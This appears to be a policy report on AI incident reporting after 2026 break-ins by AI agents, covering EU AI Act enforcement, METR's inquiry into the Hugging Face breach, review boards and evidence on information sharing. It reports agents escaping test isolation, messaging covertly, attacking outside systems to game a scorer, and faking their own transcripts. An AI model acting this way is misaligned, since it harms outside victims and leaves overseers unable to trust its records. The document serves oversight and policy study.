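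The Hugging Face breach came just before the AI Office could enforce any of this. On 31 July 2026, senior Commission officials responded to the hacking incidents by saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). Two days later, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). It can also seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, both for breaking the main rules and for supplying incomplete information.

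The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly made this threat over specific incidents.

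OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and formally requested more, according to a Euronews report relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said one topic was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Officials also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. Article 55 doesn't require an incident to happen in Europe, but the question suggests that location may matter to the case. Hugging Face is an American company with a large office in Paris.

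Fischer and Presta describe this as an investigation, as does Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). But the Commission told Bloomberg in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, formal proceedings could open in December or January.

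### Was the breach reportable?

A cautious company may report an incident to avoid an argument, so OpenAI's decision to report doesn't prove that it had to. Lawyers disagree about the harm the breach caused and about whether the AI Act covers tests of unreleased models.

Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the breach, because it did not hurt anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously damage property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission's guidance supports their view that this breach was reportable, and OpenAI would find it awkward to reject an interpretation that also appears in the code it signed, though a court could still reject it. The definition's item on fundamental rights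 might be a firmer basis for requiring a report, but only if the datasets the agents reached contained personal data.

The argument about testing is harder for the Commission. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that this exemption applies because the test was internal and the model unreleased. He also argues that the reporting duty in Article 55 covers only models already on the market. He calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. If he is right, the AI Act's reporting duty is weakest at the stage where most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened.

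The first of three replies to Küsters is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. Although OpenAI never meant to test its agents on Hugging Face, the conditions were real for Hugging Face.

The second answer is that only one of the two models was unreleased, as Arnold and Llerena note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a product available in Europe whose provider has to report serious incidents, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance emphasises in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. This answer is good for this breach but may not hold for future ones, because the unreleased model took most of the actions and a developer could avoid the duty to report by testing only unreleased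 models.

The third reply is that, under the AI Act's preamble, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. The code of practice similarly covers a model's entire life cycle. A preamble can help a court interpret an unclear article, but it can't override a clear exemption. Together, the three replies make it more likely than not that OpenAI had to report, but the question is uncertain enough that a company with a stronger reason to conceal an incident could have obtained legal advice against reporting it.

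Article 55 separately requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and Stanciuc's report suggests that officials may treat the break-ins as a failure to do this during internal research. The Commission could then impose a fine without finding that a report was missing or late, but this would give other developers less guidance on when to report.

OpenAI's other incidents show how much the threshold matters. Its agents exchanged messages in roughly 18,000 posts on an abandoned German-language wiki for two months before outside researchers found them. No measurable harm followed. The Next Web reported that the Commission had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had not reported the case. The two accounts conflict unless the report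 arrived between the two articles' publication.

In a third case, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. Such a reading is defensible under the current definition, but a developer that applied it consistently would not have reported some of the clearest warnings of the year.

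Küsters wants the Commission to use either the code or guidance on Article 55 to clarify how developers should report serious incidents that arise from tests before release. Neither route needs new legislation, so this could happen quickly. But guidance wouldn't bind a company willing to go to court, and the code binds only its signatories. A short amendment to the Act would settle the matter by removing the testing exemption whenever a model affects an outsider's system, but it would take longer.

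It would not help the AI Office learn about incidents that developers have missed. Outside researchers found both the wiki and the RubyGems activity. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. This might help, although a few officials could not read millions of transcripts either. More simply, the AI Office could take reports from researchers and victims and then ask the developer to search its records. It already has the power to demand the documents.

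## Investigations, and the evidence on whether sharing works

Reporting rules require developers to notify officials of an incident, but someone still has to find out what went wrong and warn the people who might repeat it. The AI Office can demand a developer's documents. However, GovAI notes that EU law does not require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with each other. Cybersecurity has more experience with independent investigations and shared lessons, and the results have been mixed.

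How deep an investigation needs to go depends on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists purposes such as preventing repeat accidents, revealing new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. A count of incidents and their costs is very useful to an insurer, but engineers trying to prevent a repeat need an account of the causes, which a first notice rarely contains.

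### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a board to review major cyber incidents. According to PubK Group's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*, the board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. The NTSB looks for causes and leaves liability to the courts.

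The Cyber Safety Review Board started work in February 2022. Its 15 members came from companies and from agencies such as the NSA and the FBI, and they kept their ordinary jobs. The board could interview people and publish recommendations, but it could not subpoena documents or witnesses, or make anyone follow its advice. President Biden ordered it to begin with SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign discovered in 2020, but it reviewed the Log4Shell flaw first and never published a report on SolarWinds.

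Its best-known inquiry concerned Microsoft. In mid-2023 hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, through Microsoft's cloud service. The State Department noticed first, because it paid for more detailed logs than most customers and had written its own alert. The hackers held a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems used to certify that a user had logged in, so they could forge proof of identity for other people's accounts. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021.

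After about seven months' work, the board published its report in April 2024. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called the company's security culture inadequate. The board also caught an error in a September 2023 statement by Microsoft, which gave a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. Microsoft later found no evidence for that explanation but corrected the statement only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

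Microsoft cooperated with the review, then expanded its security programme and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. That is a good result for a board without legal powers. But Microsoft had a strong reason to cooperate because it sells software to much of the federal government, and the State Department had its own logs. By contrast, in the case of Claude's false police tip, the developer held nearly all the evidence in its files.

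The board also had trouble finding members without a conflict of interest. Its deputy chair, a Google executive, stood aside from the Microsoft review. Finding independent members would probably be harder for an AI board, since most people who understand the largest models work for one of a few competing companies.

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The dismissals halted the board's inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American phone companies. Biden had created the board by executive order, so the new administration didn't need Congress's approval to dismiss its members.

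### METR's six days at OpenAI

The nearest equivalent for an AI incident is the voluntary inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI let in two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both small research organisations, for six days in July and August. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators had unusually good access in some respects. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 full transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and they spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. The first visit lasted two days. On that visit and the second, they relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set. If the inquiry had ended on its original schedule, it would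 have based its conclusions on less than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually used.

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a shared place to leave messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway, partly to help the other agents.

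In July The Decoder reported, based on OpenAI's first disclosure, that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test. METR later concluded instead that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters to anyone who runs similar tests, because locking up the answers would not help much if the trouble starts with impossible tasks and agents that can talk to each other.

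In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also faked the record of some commands. The cases METR found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Investigators of ordinary attacks know that intruders delete logs, but here the tampered records included the transcripts themselves, which most proposals for AI incident reports depend on.

METR left the largest questions open, mostly because they were outside the agreed scope. It did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. The period under review ended on 13 July, but the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that date. The investigators could not query the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted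 it.

The team could not read everything, even within its scope. It gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The copies made errors that the team took some time to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. METR saw no sign that they had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have caught a lie. A future investigator should at least check a sample of the analysis with a different developer's model.

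OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, and limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty. METR took no fee, and it says that OpenAI made no unmarked redactions important to METR's conclusions. But METR also admits that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement during drafting and editing. It stands by its findings, but an investigator that depends on invitations from developers has a reason to be lenient with them, even if its staff are honest.

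### Proposals for a permanent investigator

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that could investigate without being invited. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the president would appoint its five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board would have its own engineers and forensic experts, could subpoena witnesses, and would not assign legal fault.

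| | Cyber Safety Review Board on Microsoft | METR on Hugging Face | Markey's proposed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Part-time members from agencies and companies | Three researchers | Five appointed members and technical staff |
| Power to compel evidence | None | None | Subpoenas |
| Company's safeguards | Examined | Outside the scope | Could examine |
| Basis | Executive order | Agreement with OpenAI | Act of Congress, if it passes |

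The board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. That might leave out some of the main cases of 2026, because Hugging Face may not count as critical infrastructure and the Medicare portal belongs to another country's government. The bill also covers near misses and weaknesses in the AI supply chain, which might give the board another reason to review them. It would be simpler to cover any serious break-in by an American developer's agent, wherever the victim is.

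Even if the AI board did not assign fault, plaintiffs could still try to use its findings in court. Congress bars NTSB reports from evidence in damages suits, much as CIRCIA does for reports to CISA, and the AI board would need a similar rule. An act of Congress would also make the board harder to abolish than its predecessor, but would not fully protect it from politics, since the president removed a member of the NTSB in May 2025.

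Markey complains that developers have little incentive to disclose their failures yet control most of what the public learns. Johnson adds that developers set the scope, terms and timing when they bring in groups such as METR and Redwood. The established security firms that some critics prefer would be better at tracing an intrusion through a network, but few have much practice working out why a model acted as it did, which was most of METR's job. A serious inquiry needs both skills. Hiring an established firm would also leave the developer in control if the developer still chose the questions.

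California is trying to widen the choice of outside experts. Two new laws, described by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, require a state agency to create a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. These organisations would mainly examine models and controls. They could become a pool of investigators, but their work would not guarantee them access after an incident.

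Congress may not act soon. A bipartisan bill to create a cyber and AI review board appeared in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). But at a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December, members suggested that existing law might be enough to deal with AI-driven attacks (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

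### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief of 18 September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations for reporting rules in the EU and US states. The incidents of 2026 provide a rough test of each.

1. Require reports of near misses. This would produce earlier warnings, but the likely volume makes it the hardest recommendation to carry out as written.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The case for this is the clearest, because most of the year's known break-ins happened during tests.
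3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR's correction of the motive shows the value of this. The difficulty is capacity, because three people with a large computing budget needed six days on site to answer seven questions about one breach.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face would have benefited at once. The obvious method is to label traffic as it leaves a developer's network, but METR found that agents had also worked through a computer that an unrelated customer had rented from a cloud company. A label could easily disappear at that point, so investigators would still need the developer's logs.
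5. Specify which data developers must keep. METR's transcripts had missing sections and no times for individual actions. A good rule would cover both, and require a copy of the record that the agent cannot reach.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A trial makes sense because the effect on developers' care before an incident is uncertain. With so few developers, though, it may never produce a statistically clear answer.
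7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons. The Cyber Safety Review Board could recommend changes but not enforce them. A regulator could require a date for each repair and evidence that it works.

The fifth recommendation has some support in Congress. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report incidents, preserve forensic records, and build a way to shut down their models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

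GovAI's list probably needs an order of priority, with preserving records first. Investigators can't do much without records, and a duty to share lessons is of little use if nobody has investigated. Reports of near misses could wait until officials have shown that they can handle actual break-ins.

### What happened to automated sharing

All these proposals assume that people will use the information they receive. The longest public record of a government sharing scheme gives some reason to doubt this. CISA created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016. Participants' computers send threat indicators to CISA, which distributes them to other participants for free and in real time. The DHS inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures. The last column also includes defensive measures.

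| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | — |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

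Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, which the inspector general blamed on poor outreach. An earlier report, quoted by The Record, found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that contribute data, and a year later CISA was still working on one.

The number of indicators shared has depended mostly on the decisions of two participants. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing them, because of security concerns according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined, and it soon accounted for 89% of one of the programme's main collections and 83% of another. Without it, the total for 2024 would have been roughly 2 million.

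The programme costs about $1 million a month to run. If it cost the same in 2022, each indicator cost about $15 that year and a little over $1 in 2024. By this measure, the programme became more than ten times as efficient only because one large contributor joined.

The quality of shared information was a problem even when participation was rising. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on improving it in 2019 and 2020, and Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the finding that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". Some useful information is also held in classified systems. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 2023 on plans to make the unclassified parts easier to release.

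Only 10 of the 135 organisations approached for the inspector general's latest survey gave feedback, and none was a federal agency. Those that replied called AIS useful, but satisfied users may have been more willing to reply, and organisations that had already left had less reason to. After nine years of running AIS, the government can say how many indicators passed through it but has published very little about how many attacks they stopped.

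### Studies of notices and disclosure laws

The evidence is better on the narrower question of whether telling a system's owner about a problem gets it fixed. Researchers can test this experimentally by choosing at random which owners to tell first.

Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in April 2014, provided one opportunity. About three weeks later, Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable. They emailed a randomly chosen group of operators immediately and the rest later. About a week after the first emails, 39.5% of the operators in the first group had patched, compared with 26.8% of those not yet emailed. The emails raised the patching rate by nearly half, although most operators who received one still had not patched.

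Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, ran a smaller experiment with websites spreading malware. After 16 days, 62% of the sites whose owners or hosts had received a detailed notice were clean, compared with 45% of the sites for which no notice was sent. A brief notice without details had about as little effect as no notice. Both experiments measured repairs, which are only a step towards fewer successful attacks, and both concerned faults that the recipient could fix alone.

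Laws that require disclosure are harder to study, because legislators do not adopt them at random. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses the fact that American states passed their laws in different years. It compares identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission across states from 2002 to 2009, allowing for fixed differences between states and for national trends. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

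That estimate is most reasonably read as showing a modest benefit, though it could be too low or too high. Many victims never complain, and a notice may prompt complaints that otherwise wouldn't be made, which would hide part of the benefit. Companies that had to notify customers in one state often notified those in other states too, so the laws partly reached the comparison states. But a state that passed a law may have taken other measures against fraud around the same time, and the estimate could include their effects.

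The case for pooling threat indicators is less settled. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A Different Cup of TI?*, compared two leading commercial suppliers and found that at most 13% of one supplier's indicators appeared in the other's. Each supplier may see different threats, in which case sharing would help a great deal. Or both may sell long lists of addresses that matter to few customers. The small overlap is consistent with both explanations, so researchers would have to check which indicators detected threats in customers' networks.

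### Why success is hard to measure

If a bank blocks an address because of a warning, it usually can't tell whether an attack would have followed. Attackers may also notice the block and move to another victim, in which case the bank looks safer but the total harm stays the same.

Incident reports can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose AI agents break into 100 outside systems in one year, and developers detect and report 20% of the cases. The next year, better controls reduce the break-ins to 80, but closer monitoring raises the detection rate to 50%. Reports double from 20 to 40 even though break-ins fall by a fifth. A newspaper would probably call this the worst year yet, and a minister might conclude that the new rules had failed.

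The count also depends on what is treated as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident, or about 700 if each participating agent counts. Chance also has a large effect when there are few events, so reported break-ins could easily fall from ten to six even if nothing had improved.

Officials could publish more useful measures, such as how long the developer took to detect each break-in and tell the victim, and how many victims found out by themselves. They could also record whether a company had a failure that another company had already warned it about. The connected test environments behind the Claude and Gemini break-ins are a good baseline for this, since a working exchange should make a third case of the same kind rare. Drills, such as sending every developer a harmless test warning and checking a week later who had acted on it, could add some evidence.

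### Which findings should carry over to AI

The experiments on direct notices probably apply best to AI incidents. When an AI agent breaks into a company, the notice goes to the same sort of overworked system owner that Durumeric's team emailed. The notice needs enough detail to act on, and somebody should follow up, since silence is the most common response. OpenAI's email to Services Australia risked failing on both counts.

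AI incident sharing would probably depend on single contributors even more than AIS did. If one of the Frontier Model Forum's six members stopped sharing, the others could stop hearing about a large part of the field. But they would notice quickly and could call to ask why, whereas CISA had hundreds of participants to track.

Low participation in AIS is a poor guide to what AI developers will do. A small organisation may have left because it lacked the staff to use the data or because nobody had contacted it. A developer with thousands of engineers has enough staff, and a forum with six members can keep in touch with all of them without a recruitment strategy. The forum will also produce far fewer items than AIS, and most will be accounts that a person has to read, so counting participants and indicators would be almost useless for judging whether it works.

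The 6.1% figure should not be used to estimate the effect of sharing AI incidents. Breach laws work partly because thousands of companies fear losing customers, and because people who receive a notice can watch their bank accounts or freeze their credit. The public can do much less about an AI agent that escaped from a test. The effect on a few developers that governments and journalists already watch closely might be larger or smaller, and there are too few developers to repeat the study.

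Anonymity also offers less protection in a small field. CISA needs a company's consent before telling other federal bodies that it supplied an indicator through AIS, and this protects the company when there are dozens of contributors. But if a warning describes an unreleased model, a particular kind of test and a date in July, the other five members of the Forum will know whose it is, even with the name removed. Developers will therefore have to trust their competitors to handle the information well.
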